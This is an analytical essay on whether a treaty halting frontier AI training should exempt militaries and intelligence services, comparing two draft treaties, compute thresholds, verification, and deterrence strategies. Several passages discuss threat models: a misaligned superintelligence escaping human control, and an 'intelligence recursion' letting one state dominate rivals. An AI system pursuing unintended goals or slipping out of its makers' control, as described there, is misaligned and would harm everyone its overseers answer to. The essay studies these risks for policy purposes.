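# National-security exceptions to a moratorium on frontier AI training

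## What a training moratorium would forbid, and the forms a security exception can take

A training moratorium is an agreement between states not to train artificial intelligence (AI) models above a stated limit, usually on computation. To train a model, a developer runs software that works through a large body of data, or through practice tasks, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until the results improve. Running the finished model is called inference. "Frontier" training is training at roughly the scale of the most capable models of the day. States that agree to a moratorium have to decide whether their armed forces and intelligence services may still train models above the limit, and a provision that lets them do so is a national-security exception.

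No training moratorium is in force. The governments of the United States and China, home to the main developers, have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* treats even a slowdown by the United States alone as hypothetical, with "countless proposals" for how to do it. Civil society groups and experts have called for a global moratorium, as recorded in Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI called for limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* A company can reverse such a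 decision on its own, and the decision does not bind any military.

Anyone who wants to see what a moratorium might contain has to read drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a short draft that borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Miotti was still pressing governments to act in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a longer draft with a commentary on each article. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a halt that could last decades, until people know how to build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task) safely. They concede that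 the political will for their agreement does not exist.

Both drafts set the limit at 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would ban new training above it but let people keep using existing models. Miotti's text would also prohibit deploying, possessing or using any system over the limit, so an army would have to give up large models it had already bought.

### Why the limit counts arithmetic

FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a computer performs during training. The total measures the size of a training run regardless of its speed, so a slow cluster that runs for a year can reach the same FLOP as a fast one that runs for a week.

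The draft treaties limit computation as a proxy for dangerous abilities. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit training by what the finished model can do, but no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing it afterwards is too late if the aim is to prevent it from existing. A developer can declare a FLOP total before the run starts, because it follows from the number of chips, their speed and the days they work. Inspectors can also count the chips, which are expensive and specialised, and frontier training takes thousands of them. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical caps on military technology.

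Training compute becomes a less reliable proxy for ability over time, though. Scher and colleagues use a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP now would take about a ninth of that in two years, and a fixed limit would no longer stop it. Miotti proposes a yearly conference to revise the limit. Scher and colleagues would let their treaty body change it and also restrict research into more efficient training. If military runs are exempt, the people who carry them out may discover more efficient methods that make the limit obsolete for everyone.

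The scope of a moratorium depends on how it measures compute and defines a training run. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting the lower-precision 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic that developers can also use for training. Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher. They also define a training run broadly, as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, which is the further training of a finished model on new material. An intelligence agency that buys a commercial model and fine-tunes it on intercepted messages is therefore conducting a training run, and would break the agreement if the run were large enough.

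A moratorium could restrict chips instead of FLOP. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", under which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make chips suited only to inference. Some of the proposal's backers, writing in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, would allow internationally governed "scientific preserves" with training-capable chips. A security exception would then be a right to keep or obtain certain hardware, and disputes would be more about who holds the chips than about the size of training runs.

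### What one exempt facility could do

The standard unit for comparing clusters is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip. Scher and colleagues set it at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose a defence ministry has a data centre with 100,000 of these chips, and they achieve 40% of their theoretical speed, with the rest lost to waiting and moving data.

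- Speed of the cluster: 100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 4 × 10^19 operations a second.
- Time to reach 10^24 FLOP: about 25,000 seconds, or 7 hours.
- Total after 90 days: about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

One exempt facility could thus use about 300 times the limit in a single three-month run. That would be around 75 times the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues put at roughly 4 × 10^24. A cluster a tenth of the size would still pass the limit in about three days. These estimates leave out breakdowns and restarts, but no plausible correction would change their order of magnitude.

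Other states would probably know that such a building existed. Scher and colleagues judge that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide because of their size and power draw, and that intelligence services can probably find sites of around 10,000. But a satellite image does not show what the chips are computing. They might be running a chatbot for army clerks, simulating warheads, or training a model far beyond what the treaty allows.

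That last case would be a classified run if the state kept it secret by law. The term covers any training run whose existence, data, purpose or results a state protects in this way, even if it protects only one of them. A government may announce that it is training a model for its navy and classify only the sonar recordings used to train it, or it may deny that the run exists.

### Five legal forms

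Diplomats can write an exception in several forms, and the form they choose determines how much the other parties learn and what they can object to. The wording quoted for each form is illustrative.

A scope exclusion puts military activity outside the treaty, with a clause such as "This Agreement does not apply to activities carried out by or for the armed forces or intelligence services of a Party." The state does not have to declare an exempt run, open it to inspection or explain it, so other states have to rely on their own spies and satellites to learn of it. If they do learn of a run, they can contest only whether it falls within the exclusion. For example, if a private company trains a model under a defence contract and then sells a version to banks, other states can argue that the run was never "for" the armed forces.

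An exemption by permission, by contrast, keeps the prohibition in force until a designated body lifts it for a particular run: "A Party may conduct a training run above the limit for purposes of national defence if the Council has approved that run in advance." The approving body learns the run's size and purpose before it starts, and its members can refuse it or set conditions. Scher and colleagues include a power of this sort for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of their technical body deems safe, but they do not list defence. A ministry that applied under the last heading would have to persuade that official that its run was safe, and then avoid a veto by any member of an Executive Council that would at first consist of the United States and China. Each government would in effect need the other's permission to train a military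 model, and it is hard to imagine either relying on such a clause for the runs it cares about most.

A self-judging clause leaves the decision to the state that wants to train: "Nothing in this Agreement prevents a Party from conducting a training run that it considers necessary for its essential security interests." The key phrase, "it considers", also appears in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the post-war trade treaty. A determined government can train as much as it likes under either a self-judging clause or a scope exclusion, but only the self-judging clause keeps military runs within the treaty, so a run would breach it unless the state invoked the exception. Other states can demand that it do so, record the invocation and respond to it. Unless the clause requires notice, however, they may hear of the exception only after they have accused the state of cheating.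 They have little or no room to contest whether the run was necessary, but they can contest whether the state acted in good faith.

A clause can also let a state withhold information without exempting it from the training limit: "Nothing in this Agreement requires a Party to disclose information if it considers the disclosure contrary to its essential security interests." A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP under this clause is still a violation, and other states may say so. But they see only what the state chooses to release, and if it may withhold the FLOP total, the data and the purpose, the violation is almost impossible to prove. A careful drafter would list the information a state can never withhold, starting with the size of the run. Scher and colleagues allow no right to withhold information for runs large enough to require reporting. The state must give the technical body's staff supervised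 access to its training code and all its training data, with a log of who viewed what and safeguards against copying. Their notes list classified data among the material these precautions protect. If the state refuses adequate access, the body may forbid the run.

Withdrawal is the bluntest form of exception. A withdrawal clause might read, "A Party may leave this Agreement on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests." Miotti's draft contains essentially this clause. The departing state has to describe the events, so the others get a reason and six months' warning, during which the limit still applies. They can dispute the reason in public, but the departing state decides. In the illustration above, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs only 7 hours to pass the limit, so nearly all the warning comes from the notice period. Scher and colleagues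 worry about a related manoeuvre, in which a country joins, builds up a chip industry with the other parties' help and then withdraws. Their draft therefore makes transfers of chipmaking equipment harder to approve than transfers of chips. Unlike a state that uses one of the other exceptions, a state that withdraws gives up its claims on the other parties along with its duties to them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, it would also face a presumption against any further sale of AI chips to it.

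### Training, inspection and disclosure

A government that asks for a security exception may want to train above the limit or to keep foreign inspectors out of certain buildings. Or it may accept both the limit and the inspectors, but want to keep secret what data a model was trained on and what the model is for. People arguing about military AI often treat these three requests as one, which usually favours the widest exemption.

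A signals-intelligence agency might run a data centre with thousands of AI chips that search intercepted calls using an existing model. The agency would have a strong case for keeping a rival's engineers out, but those facts would not justify a right to train. A scope exclusion would give it that right anyway. A narrower exception would change how the site is inspected and keep the training limit in force. Scher and colleagues attempt this in their draft, which allows different verification methods for sites that are sensitive for national security, with more automated measurement, less physical access for foreign inspectors and tighter security when inspectors do enter. They acknowledge that militaries and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but insist that someone must still verify that these sites are not doing forbidden work. They also see a political risk, since parties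 with ordinary inspections may find the arrangement unfair.

The three forms of exception are easier to separate on paper than in practice. If a state keeps inspectors out of a 100,000-chip facility and offers no other way to measure its use, rivals have only the state's word that it is obeying the limit, and a cautious rival will plan as though the facility were exempt from the limit too. Secrecy about data and purpose does less damage, because an inspector who can confirm the number of chips and how heavily they were used can set an upper bound on the size of a run without learning that it was for submarine work. How much secrecy a moratorium can tolerate therefore depends on which facts the state wants to hide, and the size of the run is the most important one to verify.

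Past practice gives little guidance on how much restriction governments would accept. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, an analysis from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. This finding is relevant to both the moratorium and its exceptions, and people draw opposite conclusions from it about what the text should say.

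One position is to allow no exception, making any run above the limit unlawful regardless of who conducts it or why. Another would let each state decide what military and intelligence training its security requires. The third would permit such training above the limit only if the state declares it and keeps it within bounds the parties have agreed.

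## The case for binding military training on the same terms

Opponents of an exception argue that if a model is dangerous because of what it can do, it is as dangerous in a navy's hands as in a company's. Scher and colleagues fear above all that someone will build a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers never intended, and that people will permanently lose control of it. A defence ministry would run the same risk as a company because it would train with the same methods, and no one could confidently predict how either's model would act in situations unlike its training.

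Scher (2025) argued in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over opponents. If that is right, the usual reason to exempt armed forces, that a weapon protects the country that holds it, does not apply to a misaligned superintelligence. An exemption would let a government endanger its own population without gaining an advantage over its opponents.

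Much of the case rests on the premise that a military could not control the AI it trained. A general who thinks the army's engineers could control it will see an advantage worth having. But Scher and colleagues also worry about AI that undermines deterrence and tempts states to strike first, and about AI that helps people develop new biological weapons. Military ownership does not reduce these dangers, which can come even from models that obey their owners.

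A single exempt programme could defeat the treaty. Scher and colleagues compare a ban on superintelligence with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired weapons. A superintelligence ban that stopped all but four states would have failed. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has also argued that one reckless project in a country outside the agreement could nullify the caution of every state that had stopped. The same argument applies to a classified programme inside a member state. Such a programme would be worse in one respect, because export controls would deprive a non-member of chips, while the American or Chinese armed forces would have plenty.

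An exempt programme could also undo the ban without building anything catastrophic itself. If military researchers kept finding ways to train models with less computation and those methods leaked, others could train much more capable models without exceeding the limit. The computation needed to reach a given capability has historically fallen threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues' proposal would let anyone train at that size without oversight, and they calculate that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could complete such a run in about a week. One exempt programme would probably improve more slowly than the historical trend, which comes from a much larger field, but a single advance can bring a large gain. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the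 design behind current language models, cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

### How an exemption would pull in chips and people

Private companies now do most frontier training. A moratorium would leave them with chips they could not use for large runs and researchers who could not do the work they were hired for. If the armed forces could still train above the limit, companies would have an obvious reason to move both to military projects. A company with a defence contract might carry out an otherwise illegal run in the same building with the same engineers.

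Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and say that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. One well-funded military programme could hire a large share of that smaller group. The moratorium would then have moved frontier training into the sector that outsiders find hardest to observe.

The case for binding military training on the same terms rests on inference, since there has never been a moratorium to test it. The closest argument in print is MIRI's account of countries outside the agreement. MIRI argues that if even a few leading researchers moved to such a country, its programme would gain disproportionate capability. Member states might secretly send research there, and companies that escaped the rules could undercut those that followed them. The affected companies would then lobby their governments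 against joining.

An exempt sector at home might attract researchers more strongly than a foreign country would. They could join it without emigrating, and without the risk of arrest that MIRI wants people to face if they move abroad to do prohibited work. A government controls its own defence budget and could cap the exempt programme's chips and staff, but it would probably not want to, because the programme would be its only remaining way to pull ahead of its rivals.

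Scher worries that even under a complete ban, the United States and China might each "siphon a bit off to the side" before inspectors count their chips, and recruit top scientists for secret projects. That would be cheating, but a broad military exemption could make it lawful, and a government could then do it on a much larger scale.

A complete ban also makes cheating easier to recognise. An analyst who finds a large undeclared cluster does not have to work out whether it serves a military purpose. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that states may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside each other's military facilities, so their draft relies partly on insiders. It forbids governments to dismiss or prosecute officials and contractors who report concealed chips or prohibited runs in good faith, and it obliges states to offer them asylum. If military training were exempt, a contractor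 who reported a military run above the limit might only be leaking secrets about lawful work.

### What the two drafts require of armed forces

Miotti's draft treaty explicitly covers armed forces, requiring each state to prohibit "civilian or military" AI development above 10^24 FLOP. A separate clause forbids human-level AI and superintelligence for either purpose with no FLOP threshold, so an army that reached human-level AI with a smaller run would still break the treaty. Anyone developing or using a system above 10^21 FLOP must show that they follow safeguards, which might include risk assessments and outside audits.

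Miotti is much less specific about how to enforce this. States must report where they keep large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the draft sets no size threshold. They accept that verification must be able to detect secret facilities, but leave the rules for outside investigators and the agency that would run the system to later negotiations. The treaty takes effect after any two states ratify it, so it could at first bind only two states whose militaries have no frontier programme.

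Scher and colleagues' training ban covers the military without mentioning it. Under Article IV(1), each state agrees not to conduct a training run above 10^24 FLOP and not to permit one by anyone in its jurisdiction. A defence ministry is part of the state, so the promise not to conduct such runs covers it. The article sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement, which would apply to an intelligence agency that wanted to adapt an old commercial model to its own material.

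Article IV(2) covers runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The state must report each run in advance, and on-site inspectors from the United States and China must both approve it in writing. An American military run at a hundredth of the prohibited size would thus need a Chinese inspector's signature, and vice versa. The run could use only approved techniques. The treaty's technical body could ask for copies of the model at any stage, including the finished version, and could order a pause if it saw worrying abilities. Under Article IV(3), runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval.

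| Military run | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^21 FLOP | Free, unless the system is human-level or otherwise highly dangerous | Free |
| 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP | Lawful with safeguards | Free |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Lawful with safeguards | Lawful if American and Chinese inspectors both approve |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited without a special carve-out |
| Further training of an older model, above 10^23 FLOP | No separate limit | Prohibited |

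Article V applies to hardware regardless of what it is computing. Within 120 days, each state must move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and submit a register of the chips, with serial numbers where it has them. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building exceed the threshold, so the rule would cover sites much smaller than the giant data centres visible to satellites. States must give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. The one exception is for emergencies, when a state moving chips for safety or security reasons need only notify the treaty bodies as soon as practicable.

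### Could the concessions become a military exception?

A defence ministry might try to use two concessions in Scher and colleagues' draft. Article IV(4) allows carve-outs for activities that the Director-General, who heads the technical body, considers safe. A carve-out can permit a training run above 10^24 FLOP under the body's oversight, or create a presumption of approval for a smaller one. Article VII(5) allows lighter physical inspection at sensitive sites.

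On paper, neither concession allows an army to train AI in secret. The United States and China can each veto a carve-out, and lighter inspection leaves the training limit in place. If the technical body cannot get enough assurance that chips are being used within the rules, Article VII(3) requires the operator to switch them off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that they stay off.

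Suppose the United States has a military data centre with 100,000 chips and persuades the technical body to rely mostly on automated measurement there. Some months later, the body concludes that it can no longer rule out a large training run, so the chips should be powered off. As a member of the Executive Council, the United States can veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft does not exempt power-off orders, so the United States could block this one.

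China could then ask for a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspected site at another party's request. The whole Council, including the United States, would have to agree, and the inspected state would have to approve the individual inspectors. A formal finding that the United States had broken the agreement would apparently need American consent too, because the Council makes all its proactive decisions by consensus.

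Lighter inspection combined with a veto could therefore give two states something close to a military exception in practice. France or India could ask for lighter inspection, but neither could veto a power-off order unless it joined the Council. An American run above the limit would still be illegal. The United States would have gained protection from the treaty's own institutions, but China would still have its intelligence services and the draft's permission to take protective action, with force as a last resort.

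The two governments could also agree to create a lawful exception. They appoint and can recall the Director-General, so they could choose someone willing to call certain military runs safe, and each could decline to veto the other's runs. They could also amend the treaty to exempt their armed forces, because amendments take effect once the Council agrees, and other members have no vote. The ban on military training therefore lasts only as long as at least one of the two governments prefers it to a mutual exemption.

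The emergency powers leave a smaller gap. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP limits for 30 days. Scher and colleagues presumably have lower limits in mind, but the text does not rule out higher ones. By their estimate of chip speed, which assumes 8-bit arithmetic, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days, roughly 260 times the normal limit. A Council member could probably veto such an increase if it acted quickly.

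Better drafting could close some of these gaps by excluding military purposes from Article IV(4), allowing only downward changes in an emergency, and denying a state any veto over orders concerning its own facilities. But Scher and colleagues gave the United States and China so much control because they think no agreement is viable without both countries. A draft without those vetoes would bind the two militaries more tightly, and their governments would be less likely to sign it.

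### Would a major power sign?

The main objection to equal terms is that no major power would accept them. A government would have to stop its own military from training frontier models while relying on imperfect checks that its rivals had stopped too. If a rival kept training, the government might not find out until that rival had a decisive lead.

The two drafts differ in how much protection they leave such a government. Under Miotti's text, a state can leave on six months' notice and keep its hardware. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. If it then tries to build superintelligence, other states may still act against it. These terms follow from the belief that not even one state can be allowed to escape the restrictions. They also make signing riskier,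 because a general staff could no longer treat withdrawal as a fallback.

Scher and colleagues concede that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They argue that leaders would act if they understood the risk, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that many policies look politically impossible until they suddenly become possible, and that a near miss or a surge of public support could bring rapid change.

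MIRI also does not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. In the path it sketches, the United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. Later they would notify each other of major training runs and test ways to verify limits. They would commit to a binding ban only after these steps. This would let each military see how the checks worked before it had to depend on them.

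The reply is persuasive about a moratorium in general, but less so about one with no military exception. A leader can believe that superintelligence is dangerous and still think that the national army would handle it more carefully than a rival's. A leader might also gamble on a 10% risk of extinction but not on certain extinction. Scher and colleagues write that whoever built an aligned superintelligence might gain unrivalled military power. A leader who accepted the 10% risk but expected a rival to cheat might decide that racing was less dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders within the agreement may face a similar choice, between the risk of someone else's covert project and the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

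Governments would therefore have to both believe in the danger and be confident that their rivals had stopped, and it may be hard to achieve both at once. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist today, but warn that this may change as governments realise what superintelligence could mean for the balance of power. They hope this realisation will lead governments to negotiate, but it could also prompt them to start building in secret.

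## The case for leaving military training to each state's own judgement

A government that doubts its rivals would stop training can refuse to join a moratorium, or join one that exempts its armed forces. American strategists mostly recommend refusing. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject any treaty limit on AI. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist and semiconductor entrepreneur. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written a week before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, welcomes talks with Beijing but warns against signing anything. Neither piece discusses a military exception, but a government that shared these fears and still wanted to limit commercial training would probably insist on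 one, and on deciding for itself when to use it.

### A rival's unverified promise

If one state halts training and its rival secretly continues, the rival may gain a lead that no later ruling can undo. Dodge and Hochberg think this risk falls mainly on the United States. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own developers could ignore it. They point to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other signatories knew about and did not punish, and to the Soviet Union's poor compliance with arms control. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, similarly described a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament" in September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *US Should Dominate China on AI, Not ‘Unliterally Disarm’*.

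R Street describes two ways a treaty can hurt the states that obey it. Japan left the naval treaty system openly in 1934, after the other powers had spent years designing their fleets around its tonnage limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, stayed in, and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street expects both problems with AI, because a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same from outside as one that violates it.

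The naval example supports a military exception quite well. A state whose army had kept training large models would still have the people and methods it needed if a rival walked out. The biological example is weaker, because the convention has no inspectorate, whereas the draft AI treaties at least propose one. R Street also objects that a model's parameter count is a poor guide to its abilities, but the drafts count chips and computation instead. The hardwired-pause researchers estimate in Mint that training far beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Throughout that time, the cheat would have to pass the chips off as a commercial inference business.

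Dodge and Hochberg say that computation does not lend itself to inspections or ceilings. Yet they want Washington to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, which it can do only if it knows where the chips go. They admit that current controls can be evaded, and cite a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Better tracking would help enforce both an export ban and a treaty, but a treaty would also need access to sites inside China, which export controls do not provide. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that no current technology can confirm a Chinese halt with confidence.

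Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that restraint is rational only when each side is confident that the other is also constrained. She concludes that a pact can work without trust, but that it needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The argument from survival therefore justifies discretion only while the available checks are too weak to catch a dangerous run in time.

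Stopping may also do less harm than the strategists suggest. An international relations scholar argues in Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) that an American slowdown would slow China too. One possible reason is that a follower who learns from the leader's models has less to copy once the leader stops. Dodge and Hochberg believe that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. This would not reassure a general who fears a secret programme that no longer needs to copy others.

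### Defence against AI-enabled attack

"The best counter for a sophisticated AI is a better one," Dodge and Hochberg write. (They say that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, drafted most of the section containing this line and that they edited it.) They describe how Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found thousands of unknown security flaws across every major operating system and browser, and how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool to automate 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign. The group targeted about thirty organizations and penetrated roughly four. The argument goes that a state facing attackers with such tools cannot accept a limit on its own AI.

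But both examples involve commercial models. The spies used a product that their targets could also have bought. Anthropic responded to Mythos's discoveries by giving selected defenders early access to the model, so they had the strong model they needed without training one themselves.

Armed forces, too, now mostly use existing AI models rather than train new ones. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, and office work among the benefits. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with eight companies to deploy their AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Stanley said that up to 2 million people a week use the department's AI platform, compared with about 80,000 users of AI across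 the department before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* calls adoption at scale the critical next step for American defence. All these uses could continue under Scher and colleagues' draft, or under a hardwired pause that allows inference-only chips. A defence ministry has a far stronger complaint against Miotti's draft, which would take away its large models.

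Armed forces also need to adapt models to secret material and unusual tasks. Scher and colleagues would allow up to 10^23 FLOP for further training of an older model. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time could train on about 170 billion tokens, or more than 100 billion words. That is probably enough to teach it a new language or the contents of a large archive. Practice by trial and error uses up the allowance faster, because generating each attempt also takes computation. If each attempt at a hacking exercise ran to 100,000 tokens, the model could make a little over a million attempts. An agency might find this tight, but it could ask for a higher limit on adaptation without asking for a general right to train.

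New frontier training is harder to justify as defence. If every state obeys the moratorium, no attacker will have a stronger model than the best one already available to defenders. An attacker could get ahead if a rival state cheated, but then the case depends on the first argument. Attackers might also win with models only as good as the defenders', since they need just one unpatched flaw. A more capable model might help defenders catch up, but it could also find flaws to exploit, and other states could not know which use its owner intended.

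Improving efficiency poses a slower threat. Suppose the best existing model took 10^27 FLOP to train. At the historical threefold yearly gain, someone training at the 10^24 limit would match that model in a little over six years. Existing models would be enough for defenders for several years, and the parties could use that time to lower the limit. A government may still want more than existing models provide. The American security memorandum of June 2026 seeks joint research that companies "cannot undertake alone", according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

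### What a foreign inspector would learn

An intelligence agency's training data can reveal which phone lines it taps and whose messages it can decrypt. The tasks it uses to test a model can reveal its targets. An inspector who reads the training code may also learn how to train a similar model with fewer chips. The agency therefore believes that review by a rival would give away some of the advantages it exists to protect.

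Dodge and Hochberg fear that China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would spread AI know-how in the same way that Atoms for Peace spread nuclear know-how. Atoms for Peace was the American proposal of 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision, and some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Dodge and Hochberg add that arms control can leave a party that complies knowing less about the restricted weapons than one that cheats and keeps building them.

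All this supports inspections that reveal less, rather than a right to train above the limit. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), though sceptical of voluntary halts, favour AI-assisted inspections of data centres and checks on chip locations. If such methods can establish whether a forbidden run took place, without exposing its data, the case for keeping inspectors out is much weaker.

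### A narrower treaty that states would join

The fourth argument is that although an exception weakens a moratorium, a weaker treaty that includes the major powers may restrain more training than a strict one without them. The history of nuclear testing gives this some support. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive test ban differed only on how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit. Later that year the two sides instead signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed underground tests.

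That treaty had no general exception for armed forces, and it bound them wherever the parties could check compliance without entering each other's territory. It ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, but both countries went on testing underground for decades. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* also stresses that the two governments had achieved nothing substantive in nuclear talks before the Cuban Missile Crisis. Fear after the crisis may have done as much to produce the agreement as its narrower scope did.

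The European Union's AI Act comes closer to an exception for armed forces. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (TNW, 2026) but still regulates a large civilian market. However, its members were not relying on it to stop one another's secret military programmes, which a moratorium would have to do.

A government should prefer a treaty with a military exception to a complete ban if the treaty would stop more frontier training on average. It would do so if the chance that the major powers join it, multiplied by the share of frontier training it would stop, is greater than the chance that they join a complete ban. For example, if the major powers have a 5% chance of joining a complete ban and a 30% chance of joining a treaty that would stop half of frontier training, the ban would stop 5% of training on average and the treaty would stop 15%.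 These numbers are invented, and the share of training the treaty would stop is the hardest to estimate, because companies might move their work into defence contracts.

The calculation also gives every prevented run equal weight. Stopping half of frontier training may help a great deal if the main danger is criminals misusing commercial models, but if it is a misaligned superintelligence, one exempt programme could defeat the treaty's purpose.

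An exception might not persuade the major powers to join anyway. Harris calls a treaty a non-starter because the United States Senate would have to ratify it. He expects an AI disaster would instead push Trump and Xi to negotiate directly.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The most developed alternative to a negotiated halt is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger a pause. If the parties cannot verify a treaty, each will suspect the other of working in secret and will continue its own work.

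Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how the threat of intervention by rivals, rather than a promise to stop, could restrain states. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Suppose one state begins an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems research better AI without human help. Its lead over other states might grow very quickly. It could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the result, perhaps even disabling their nuclear deterrents, and it would also endanger them if it lost control. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before it succeeds, and the knowledge that they might do so should discourage anyone from starting.

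The threat escalates in stages. A state first spies on the rival project. It might then use insiders or hackers to corrupt the training quietly, and later attack the data centre's power or cooling openly. Bombing the data centre is a last resort. To keep the conflict from escalating out of control, the strategy recommends that states tell one another what would provoke them, permit inspections that protect confidential material, and avoid fortifying data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. Its other two parts are keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, and strengthening the national economy and armed forces, partly through wider military use of AI. It allows states to develop superintelligence later, under close supervision.

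Under MAIM, each state decides what to train, but its rivals may sabotage the project. A clause declaring a military run lawful would not prevent this, and the run with the greatest military promise would be the most likely target. An army could still train models well above 10^24 FLOP if its rivals did not see them as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja also see deterrence as a possible route to enforceable agreements, because states will not accept a halt unless they can detect and stop violations. MAIM could therefore support a moratorium that also bound armed forces.

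Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, argue that a state loses its programme whether it halts voluntarily or is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the longer draft treaty, raises a similar objection.

The objection can be put in numbers. Let *V* be the value of success, *s* the chance that sabotage works, and *K* the harm a failed attempt brings beyond the loss of the programme. Racing is worthwhile if (1 − *s*) × *V* is greater than *s* × *K*. To deter the attempt, *K* must exceed a ninth of *V* if sabotage works nine times in ten, and all of *V* if it works half the time. If *K* is zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work.

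Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even if a state races anyway. The state must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and if it fortifies its data centres while refusing to negotiate, other states learn how dangerous its intentions are. This is a good argument that sabotage could delay a determined state, but a weaker argument that it would stop the state from trying.

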